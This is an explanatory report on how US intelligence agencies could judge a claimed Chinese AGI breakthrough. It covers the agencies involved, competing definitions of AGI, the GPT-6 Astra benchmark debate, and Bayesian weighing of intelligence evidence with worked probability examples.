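# Intelligence assessment of a possible Chinese AGI breakthrough: what evidence would count and how to weigh it

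## The question and the agencies that must answer it

To assess a possible Chinese AGI breakthrough, intelligence agencies must judge, from incomplete and partly secret evidence, whether a laboratory in China has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) or is close to building it. AGI here means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. A breakthrough means a gain in capability large enough to change who leads, rather than steady catching up. The United States government has the most reason to make this judgement, because US companies have led the field and US officials regard China as their main rival in it.

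Analysts would have to make a judgement when a report reaches Washington that a Chinese laboratory has AGI. The report might come from an employee of the laboratory, an intercepted call between two officials, or an American company trying to explain a competitor's sudden progress. The president's advisers will ask whether it is true, and some will want to act before anyone is sure. If the report is true and analysts dismiss it, the United States loses time it could have used to protect its networks and adjust its defence plans. If it is false and they believe it, the government may cut short safety testing at home or provoke a crisis abroad over a system that does not exist.

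In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) define strategic technological surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and therefore requires a major response. They count the Chinese company DeepSeek's arrival in 2025 as a strategic shock, because policymakers in Washington had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. They also warn that a real scientific breakthrough can be hard to tell from an error when the first reports appear. Their example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place under ordinary conditions, which would have transformed energy production if other scientists had reproduced it.

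### Collection and analysis

An intelligence assessment is a reasoned judgement, usually written, about something a decision maker needs to know and cannot find out directly. For example, the US intelligence community (IC), the group of agencies that collect and analyse intelligence, assesses that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. This assessment appears in the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), a public report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It is an inference about the leaders' intentions. A photograph of landing craft or an intercepted order could strengthen or weaken it, but would still need interpreting.

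Agencies divide this work into collection and analysis. Collectors obtain information and describe where it came from. Analysts compare it with everything else they have, consider other explanations, and state their conclusions and how sure they are. Suppose an officer reports that an engineer in Hangzhou says his laboratory's new model does the work of its research staff. The officer has established only that the engineer said it. Analysts must judge whether the model can do the work, how much of the laboratory the engineer sees, and why he is talking. Agencies keep the two jobs apart partly because an officer who has spent years recruiting a source has a stake in believing him.

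Good intelligence collection doesn't always prevent surprise. Langan Riekhof and Lin recount that before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts detected the Communist buildup in Vietnam but misread it because of an assumption, and did not expect a major attack during the holiday. They name three other common causes of surprise: deliberate deception, leaders too busy with current events to attend to an unlikely one, and bureaucratic barriers that keep pieces of information apart. All of these could affect a judgement about Chinese AI, and more collection would fix only some of them.

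The information itself comes mainly from four kinds of source.

- **Human intelligence** comes from people with access, such as an employee or an official. A person can explain what a laboratory intends, which no photograph shows, but can also be mistaken, boastful or under the control of the other side.
- **Signals intelligence** comes from intercepted communications and electronic data. It can catch people speaking candidly. It can also catch them repeating a rumour, or a claim they have inflated to impress a superior.
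- **Imagery** comes from satellites and aircraft. It can show a data centre under construction, with its power lines and cooling equipment. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, and imagery cannot show what those files do.
- **Open sources** include research papers, company statements, procurement notices, job advertisements and the models that Chinese developers release to the public. For AI they are unusually rich, because several of the leading Chinese laboratories let anyone download their models and test them.

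The last of these is an advantage over older problems such as foreign nuclear programmes, since no government ever released its weapons for others to test. But it covers only what a laboratory chooses to release, and one with a decisive lead might have good reason to release nothing.

### Who does the work in the United States

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the intelligence community and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, took office on 3 August 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts in his office, combines the agencies' views, as it did for the threat assessment, and the director does not normally write the analysis. In March, his predecessor told the House intelligence committee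 that she was presenting the community's assessments and not her personal opinions (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*).

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) runs human sources abroad and has a large analytic staff. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive, but that AGI could reshape both intelligence and national security. The newspaper used a stricter definition than the one above, requiring systems to perform at least as well as humans across *all* cognitive domains. Ellis also conceded that the intelligence community had historically not monitored technological and economic targets effectively enough. He was arguing for a change of culture, so he had some reason to exaggerate past failings. But he is a senior official criticizing his own profession, and his admission bears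 directly on how much Washington would know when the report arrived.

Two other agencies matter for their specialities. The National Security Agency collects signals intelligence, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency interprets imagery.

Much of the technical knowledge lies outside the traditional spy agencies. Energy Department laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Their scientists can judge whether a computing project of a claimed size is plausible. At the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, including Chinese ones, for capabilities and security risks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules on advanced chips, so it knows a good deal about which chips companies have asked to sell, and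 to whom.

Under these mandates, no single agency could answer the question alone. The CIA might hold the original report and know the source's track record. The National Security Agency could look for people at the laboratory discussing the same result, and imagery analysts could look for a data centre large enough to have produced it. If a version of the model were available, CAISI could test it. The National Intelligence Council would then have to combine this evidence into one judgement and record where the agencies disagreed. Access to the model is the weak point, because all other evidence of what it can do is indirect.

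America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that the intelligence community, the Energy Department and CAISI work with the National Security Council and the White House science office to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Frontier models are those among the most capable at the time. The plan also gave CAISI a part in assessing the capabilities of American and adversary systems. These recommendations create no legal duty, so an administration can drop or underfund them.

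Congress has legislated more on related matters than on the question itself. Section 617 of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2021 requires the annual threat assessment, but that requirement covers threats of every kind. The Cipher Brief reports that in its latest defence authorization act, Congress banned the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek and told the Pentagon's chief digital officer to build a common framework for assessing and buying AI. Those provisions govern the AI that the American government uses and do little to establish what a Chinese laboratory has built. Matthew Wein, a former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, told the same publication that a national strategy would help companies understand how the government assesses China's capabilities, which suggests that companies do not clearly understand this now.

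### The public judgement of March 2026

The threat assessment, which ODNI published on 18 March 2026 with information up to 14 March, is the intelligence community's most authoritative public statement on the subject. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that it gives AI more prominence than the two previous editions did. ODNI's brief judgement on China is that the United States leads in AI innovation, including advanced chip design, and that China is "the most capable competitor". ODNI also says that China aims to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030, and is spreading the use of AI at home and abroad using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships.

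The document does not use the term AGI. ODNI also does not estimate how far behind the Chinese laboratories are or how likely one of them is to overtake. Analysts use "probably" and "almost certainly" elsewhere in the report, but they attach no such expression of probability to their statements about China's aims. The previous year's edition, as quoted by Dawn, judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

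The section on quantum computing, which directly follows the AI discussion, is more precise. ODNI names a specific capability, a quantum computer able to break current encryption, and states that no country has built one, so readers know what would count as a change. The AI section has no equivalent threshold, so the public text provides no baseline for assessing a claim that China had crossed one.

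The assessment concentrates on the most direct and serious threats of roughly the next year, and a Chinese AGI expected within that time would surely have qualified. Its omission is therefore weak evidence that the intelligence community did not then expect one. The evidence is weak because the document is unclassified and the community offers policymakers more in a classified setting. Analysts may also have had no common view, or have found the term too vague to use.

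### Chinese AI at the end of 2026

China's best-known developers are the start-ups Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai and the technology group Alibaba, all of which released or previewed strong models during 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, but slipped to ninth by mid-September as American developers released newer ones. Most public comparisons place the leading Chinese models some months behind the American frontier. Part of their progress may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. On 8 September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively and without permission, and Beijing rejected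 the charge. Chips remain the main constraint. Washington has long restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China, and in November BIS (2026) extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the output of 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Earlier in the year, however, the Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip that China's suppliers could not then easily replace. The Cipher Brief found that no deliveries had followed, because Beijing was steering buyers towards domestic makers.

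This evidence makes a sudden Chinese lead look unlikely but does not rule it out. The rankings cover publicly available models. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also operates non-public models. American laboratories have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the rankings suggest.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put the DNI, Jay Clayton, in charge of a White House task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", in addition to his existing job. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to produce a report on the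 risks and opportunities of AI and the role of the federal government. In his announcement, Trump charged the group with ensuring that America continues to lead the world in AI, but he did not list assessing foreign laboratories among its duties.

One benefit of the appointment is that a warning about a Chinese laboratory would quickly reach the people who decide AI policy, since the official responsible for the warning would be one of them. One cause of surprise that Langan Riekhof and Lin describe is information failing to reach the right decision maker in time.

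It also weakens the separation between intelligence analysis and policy advocacy. Analysts are supposed to inform policy without arguing for one, and under federal law national intelligence should be objective and independent of political considerations. Clayton took a side in the policy debate in September, when he rejected calls to pause AI development because other countries were continuing with it, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). A finding that China was close to AGI would support that position, while a finding that it was far behind would support the claim that the administration's policy of keeping the lead was working. Neither incentive shows that anyone will bend the analysis, and the National Intelligence Council still stands between the director and the raw reports. But sceptics in Congress or allied governments would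 have grounds to ask for the evidence and any dissenting views before accepting a dramatic conclusion from his office.

The task force's name adds a practical difficulty. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reported that on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, and asked for a proposed federal definition of the term. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans. BIS already follows the new usage, and its November announcement calls AI chips "super intelligence (SI) chips". An official paper could now say that China has advanced super intelligence and mean only that China has good AI, which nobody disputes.

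## What claim is being tested

The claim that China has AGI is hard to check because analysts define AGI differently. Two analysts could agree on everything a Chinese system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. To make the claim testable, they have to break it into narrower claims that evidence could refute. For example, a test could show whether a laboratory in Hangzhou has a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help.

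Policy advice has sometimes skipped this step. In its 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project proposed to infer the American and Chinese positions in the competition partly from each country's language models, private investment, new companies, patents and publications. Apart from the quality of the models, these figures measure the size of an industry and are weak evidence of what any system can do. The memo also proposed that the National Security Council prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems turned against the United States, but it did not explain how anyone would establish that a Chinese system was AGI.

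### Four definitions and what an observer could see

An early definition of AGI comes from a 1997 paper on international security, quoted by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Under that definition, AI must be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later definitions differ in what they measure, so the evidence an outsider would look for depends on the definition.

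Many definitions of AGI compare AI with people over a wide range of mental tasks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), defines AGI as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets a more exact standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities, such as mathematics and long-term memory storage, and scores each system from 0 to 100%. The score is an average, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average can hide a missing ability. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in long-term memory storage would score 90%, even though it would forget whatever it learned on the job.

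An observer could establish whether a system meets such a definition only by testing it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, recommends using private test questions and an independent auditor, and giving the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A Chinese laboratory with a secret model would have little reason to cooperate with such testing.

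Google DeepMind's earlier scheme grades systems instead of sorting them into AGI and not AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates performance and generality separately. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. Analysts could use these grades to turn a vague report of "AGI" into a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "Competent at most cognitive tasks". But the scheme gives outsiders little to look for. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one of the scheme's six principles is to judge a system by its potential, not its deployment. A laboratory could therefore have a Competent AGI that nobody outside had used, and the absence of any economic effect would not count against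 the claim.

Economic definitions tie AGI to visible effects. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar test but limits it to cognitive work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists signs that a country is earning substantial returns from AI, including private financial data, general economic statistics and public discussion of how organisations use it. These signs would come late, because a laboratory might have the system for months before companies reorganised their work around it. Negele and colleagues also warn against inferring capability directly from adoption rates.

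A fourth definition requires AI that can take over the work of improving AI. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar definition, applying the label AGI only to systems that keep improving themselves without human help across many kinds of test. An outsider might see a laboratory release better models at a faster rate while its research staff stayed the same size, but more chips or one good idea from a human researcher could produce the same pattern. This definition is still the most relevant to whether a lead would last, because a laboratory that automated its research first might keep pulling ahead.

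Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the DeepMind levels, the ten-ability score and definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone and says that others still need to repeat the exercise. The disagreement between the task-based definition and the ten-ability score is still informative because both compare AI with an educated adult, but the first counts successes on many tasks while the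 second looks for weaknesses in any ability.

### The five claims inside "China has AGI"

A government that asks whether China has AGI usually wants to know five things:

1. The capability exists.
2. It is general.
3. It exceeds the best American system.
4. China can run it at useful scale.
5. The lead will last.

Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the next. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was remarkably capable but not general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives it as an example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI" under the DeepMind scheme. A report that a Chinese system has beaten every human expert at one difficult task may well be true and still be no evidence of the range of tasks the system can do.

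China could also have AGI without being ahead. If American and Chinese models both matched a well-educated adult, "China has AGI" would be true, but China would not have taken the lead. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* sets a stricter test for leadership, requiring a Chinese model to reach first place on a major leaderboard that covers broad ability and stay visible there after routine updates. Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, a widely followed leaderboard, but none had taken and held first place. A secret system would not appear on a public leaderboard, so it would have to be compared some other way.

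A model can be the best in the world and still cost too much to use widely. In 2025, Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported that running OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles, cost about $30 per puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. At those rates, a million tasks would cost $30 million or $3 billion. Prices have changed since, but a Chinese laboratory short of chips could face the same difficulty with a stronger system. It could demonstrate the system to officials but be unable to supply it to the armed forces, or even to all its own researchers. CNAS similarly argues that a state with AGI would gain power from it only where AGI did valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives.

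Leads can also be brief. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, and 49.2% on a programming test, against 48.9%. With margins this small, whoever released a model most recently could be ahead, and Kimi K3's fall in the rankings shows how quickly a model can lose its position. A claim of Chinese leadership should therefore specify a date and give some reason to think that American laboratories could not soon match the result.

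Breaking up the claim also helps analysts avoid overestimating its probability. If an analyst thinks each of the five claims is 80% likely, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The conclusion that China has a usable and lasting lead in AGI would then be more likely false than true, even though every part of the report would look credible.

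### Five explanations for the same report

Analysts need rival explanations to compare with a dramatic report about a Chinese laboratory. Each explanation has different implications for the five claims.

| Hypothesis | What has happened | What follows for the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Real breakthrough | The laboratory has made a gain large enough to change who leads | The capability exists, is general and exceeds the best American system; scale and duration remain open |
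| Near parity by steady progress | Ordinary improvements have brought the laboratory close to the American frontier | The capability exists and may be general, but any lead is small |
| Copying | The laboratory stole a model or distilled one from its outputs | The capability exists, but probably does not exceed the original by much |
| Exaggeration or error | The developer has overstated or misread its own results | The capability is weaker than the report suggests |
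| Strong but narrow system | The laboratory excels in one field | The capability exists and may exceed American systems in that field, but it is not general |

Steady progress by Chinese labs would not require an unusual event. The State of AI Report cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed, though most comparisons still show a lag. Either way, a Chinese model that matched the best American one would be much less surprising than one that far surpassed it.

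People can exaggerate a result without lying. Science News noted that o3's success on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, may have been partly due to OpenAI's access to the test data during development. OpenAI had also helped pay for the test. A laboratory director in Hangzhou could make a similar mistake and sincerely report a breakthrough, and an intercepted call would then record the director's honest but mistaken belief.

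Some of these explanations can be true at the same time. A laboratory might steal an American model, improve it, and end up near parity, or it might exaggerate what a narrow system can do. Analysts can still weigh the explanations against each other by asking which one accounts for most of the reported gain. The distinction between copying and discovery matters even when the resulting models perform equally well, because a laboratory that depends on copying may fall behind once it loses access to the original.

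### GPT-6 Astra

A recent American release shows that it is hard to judge whether a system is AGI even when the system is public. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press account quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

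Much of the dispute concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test of small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then reach the goal. People can solve all the games. On launch day, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. The foundation's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. Those scores are the best under each harness, and they used different reasoning settings. At the same "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with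 the adapter, and the adapter run cost less than half as much.

Which score to use depends on the claim. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, and on it Astra scored 62.7% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% and so overstated the jump. There is a better case for using the higher score to judge what Astra can do in practice. OpenAI had argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness understated Sol's ability in the same way. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, but they concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

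The harness, the software around a model, could also mislead intelligence analysts. TNW reports that Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. A report that a Chinese model had "solved" the test would therefore be consistent with either a real breakthrough or a clever harness around a model no better than those already on sale.

Astra's status is also unclear under the definitions. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most of the real world.

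Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides OpenAI's economic definition into breadth and autonomy, and finds that Astra advanced mainly in autonomy. Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating business workflows. Neither score shows that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that Astra ranked well below its predecessor on an independent test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. To grade Astra on the DeepMind levels, testers would need to compare it with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, but the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mainly compare it with other models. As for automated research, OpenAI said that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which is only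 one part of AI research.

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived". The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Outside testers could run Astra, and OpenAI had published dozens of scores. With a secret Chinese system, analysts might have only one engineer's account of one score, with no record of the harness or the cost. The Chinese term for AGI is also ambiguous. A well-placed source could supply the laboratory's internal test records, which would show what the system had done, but analysts would still disagree about whether it was AGI.

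### Why there may be no moment of arrival

There may be no clear date on which China achieves AGI, although the word "breakthrough" implies one. CNAS warns that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable". It describes four phases, from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it, and says they might blur together. Brockman's claim also lacked a definite date. He suggested that people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

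The definition of AGI matters partly because AI abilities are uneven. Negele and colleagues describe a "jagged frontier", where AI systems excel at some hard tasks but fail at easier ones. In 2025, a version of Anthropic's Claude could sometimes do hours of work that would challenge a junior software engineer, but it could not reliably run a small vending machine business. If abilities arrive at different times, the date of AGI depends on which ones the definition requires.

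A sudden jump remains possible, and ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change". Yet OpenAI's own table gives Astra 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure of ability, against 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Analysts who rely on a single signal could therefore miss a real change or announce one that appears on only one test. They would do better to choose several thresholds in advance and record when a Chinese system crosses each one. CNAS similarly recommends that the government track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds.

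### Whether to drop the word

Some researchers would abandon the term "AGI". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues one version of this view. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that he did not think it mattered whether AI systems were generally intelligent. Applied to intelligence work, the argument is that a president needs to know whether a Chinese model can do a few dangerous things, such as break into power networks or help design a biological weapon, rather than whether it is AGI.

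OpenAI classed its Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The company then restricted the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers. It did not need to decide whether Astra was AGI to do this. ODNI took the same approach to quantum computing in its March assessment.

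A short list of dangers can miss important capabilities, though. Suppose analysts check a new Chinese system for cyberattack and biological weapons design and find it no better than known models at either. The same system might do most of the work of an AI laboratory, and so give China a lead that grew every month. The analysts could add AI research to their list, but they would then have reason to add weapons engineering, military planning and industrial design, and each addition would bring the list closer to a measure of generality. They could also check only for capabilities they had thought of, and a general system is the kind most likely to have others.

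Analysts cannot keep the term "AGI" out of the debate, because sources will use it, officials will repeat it, and its definition affected what participants recommended in RAND's exercises. Analysts can leave the term out of their findings, but they still need to say how broad a system's abilities are. To make a finding usable, analysts might report that a named laboratory's system completes most of the laboratory's research engineering tasks without supervision, that it costs less than the staff who used to do them, and that no American system known to the government could do the same on a given date. An analyst who disagreed with that finding would know which evidence to look for.

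## How far a piece of evidence should move a judgement

Once analysts have a claim precise enough to be wrong, they must decide how much each new report should change their view of it. Most reports about a Chinese laboratory will be partial, and few will settle the question alone. Probability theory gives an exact rule for combining such evidence, but intelligence agencies more often teach a looser method that uses a table and no numbers. Both methods depend on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

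### Diagnostic evidence

Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, illustrates this with fever in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). A doctor can infer from a fever that a patient is ill, but learns little about which illness the patient has, because many illnesses cause fever. Similarly, an order for more chips is weak evidence that a Chinese laboratory has AGI, because a laboratory trying to catch up would also want more chips.

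The likelihood ratio measures how diagnostic a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose analysts think a laboratory would have a 50% chance of ceasing to publish research if it had made a breakthrough, and a 25% chance if it had not. The ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.25, or 2. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not move the judgement, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the hypothesis.

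Evidence can fit a hypothesis very well and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. If 90% of laboratories with a breakthrough would order more chips, but 85% of those without one would too, the ratio is only about 1.06. An analyst who asks only whether a laboratory with AGI would probably order more chips will answer yes, but will learn almost nothing about whether this laboratory has AGI.

A ratio of 4 means that the evidence is four times as likely if the laboratory has AGI as if it does not. This is easy to mistake for the odds that the laboratory has AGI, which also depend on how likely AGI was before the evidence arrived.

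### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule combines the starting probability with the evidence. It is simplest when written in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Analysts start by giving a 2% chance, or odds of 2 to 98 (1 to 49), to the hypothesis that a Chinese laboratory already under watch has made a real breakthrough. They then learn that the laboratory has a large new cluster, meaning a group of AI chips linked to work as one machine. Later the laboratory stops publishing, and finally a human source reports that the laboratory has AGI. The table starts with 10,000 imaginary situations of this kind and, for each new piece of evidence, removes those in which that evidence would not have appeared.

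| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | True cases left | False cases left | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Large new cluster | 60% | 20% | 3 | 120 | 1,960 | 6% |
| Publishing stops | 50% | 25% | 2 | 60 | 490 | 11% |
| Source reports AGI | 40% | 10% | 4 | 24 | 49 | 33% |

The three ratios multiply to 24, so the final odds are 24 to 49 and the probability is 24/73, or about 33%. Although all three pieces of evidence favour a breakthrough, the claim is still about twice as likely to be false as true. But analysts who dismissed it for that reason would be ignoring a rise from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 3.

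The ratio for the human source deserves particular suspicion. Agencies commonly grade reports from human sources with the Admiralty system, which uses a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites unpublished research in which 82 intelligence experts turned these grades into probabilities. On average, they gave a report with the best grade, A1, a 93% chance of being true. A "possibly true" report got 61% if it came from a "fairly reliable" source (C3) and 53% if nobody could judge the source's reliability (F3).

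If a source is equally likely to be right whether the claim is true or false, these figures imply ratios of about 13, 1.6 and 1.1. A newly recruited engineer in Hangzhou might well start at F3, and his report would then raise a 2% probability to about 2.3%. The ratio of 4 in the example requires a source who is right 80% of the time. Even a good grade may mislead, because it reflects the source's general record. An engineer who has always been right about staff changes may not know what the new model can do.

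### Reports that share a cause

Multiplying ratios can count the same information twice. Suppose the laboratory signs a secret contract with the armed forces, and management bans publication. The staff conclude from the sudden secrecy that the laboratory must have reached AGI, and an engineer tells this to an American officer. The publication ban and the engineer's report both result from the contract, and the engineer knows little more than analysts could have guessed from the lack of publications.

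To avoid this error, analysts have to ask how much more likely a breakthrough would make the second report, given that they already have the first. If the silence and the engineer's report jointly carry a ratio of 4, the silence contributes a factor of 2 and the report only another factor of 2. Together with the cluster, the total ratio is 12 instead of 24, the odds are 12 to 49, and the probability is about 20%. Analysts who know where the three reports came from should therefore be a good deal less convinced than those who treat them as independent.

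People find it hard to allow for overlap between pieces of evidence. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which participants rated two perfectly correlated clues as though they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious made the error worse. Analysts therefore need each report's history as well as its content, including whom the source spoke to and what he had already heard. Agencies often withhold these details to protect the source, so one report that reaches several agencies by different routes can look like several reports.

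Sources who have never met can also add less than their number suggests, because "no breakthrough" covers four explanations, some of which make a false report more likely than others. Suppose that, if there is no breakthrough, the chances are 50% for near parity, 20% for copying, 20% for exaggeration or error, and 10% for a strong but narrow system. Suppose also that the engineer would report AGI in 4%, 5%, 25% and 20% of those cases, respectively. The overall chance of a false report is then 10%, as in the table. But the engineer would report AGI 40% of the time if there were a breakthrough and 25% of the time if there were exaggeration or error, so the report favours the first explanation over the second by a ratio of only 1.6.

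After the engineer's report, exaggeration accounts for half of the remaining cases without a breakthrough. A second engineer, recruited separately and equally well placed, would multiply the odds of a breakthrough by about 2.2 instead of 4, because analysts would be deciding mainly between a breakthrough and an exaggeration, and engineers tend to say the same thing in both cases. A test record would then shift the judgement more than a third engineer's report.

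### Where the starting probability comes from

No state is known to have built AGI, so analysts cannot look up how often claims of an AGI breakthrough have been true. They can still roughly estimate a starting probability in a few ways.

One way to set a starting probability is to count related events. In the four years or so since OpenAI released ChatGPT, no Chinese laboratory has taken and held first place in the main public rankings. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has not happened in *n* periods and nothing else is known about it, its chance of happening in the next period is 1 in (*n* + 2). With 48 months, this gives 1 in 50, or 2%, for the next month. With four years, it gives 1 in 6, or 17%, for the next year. The results don't conflict, since a year gives more time for a change, but a figure like 2% means little without a period. Both figures are for any Chinese laboratory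 taking the lead in public rankings, so the figure for a particular laboratory should be lower, and so should the figure for AGI, which is a higher bar.

Analysts can break the event into parts. Suppose an analyst sees a 20% chance that any laboratory in the world has reached the chosen threshold by now and, if one has, a 10% chance that this laboratory got there first. The combined probability is 2%. This makes disagreements easier to locate, because two analysts may agree about China and differ only on whether AGI is near at all.

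Past claims of AGI are a third, discouraging comparison. Brockman's claim for GPT-6 Astra, for example, is still in dispute. But a company president speaking at a product launch has different motives from an engineer speaking secretly to a foreign intelligence officer, and it is unclear how much we can infer about one's claim from the other's.

Reasonable analysts could start from probabilities that differ by a factor of ten or more. A sceptic might give each of the two parts above a 5% chance and so start at 0.25%. A colleague who thinks AGI is close and China strong might start at 10%. If both accept the three original ratios, the sceptic ends at about 6% and the colleague at about 73%. The evidence multiplies both analysts' odds by 24, but they would still give the president opposite advice. The sceptic would need evidence with a combined ratio of about 400 to reach even odds.

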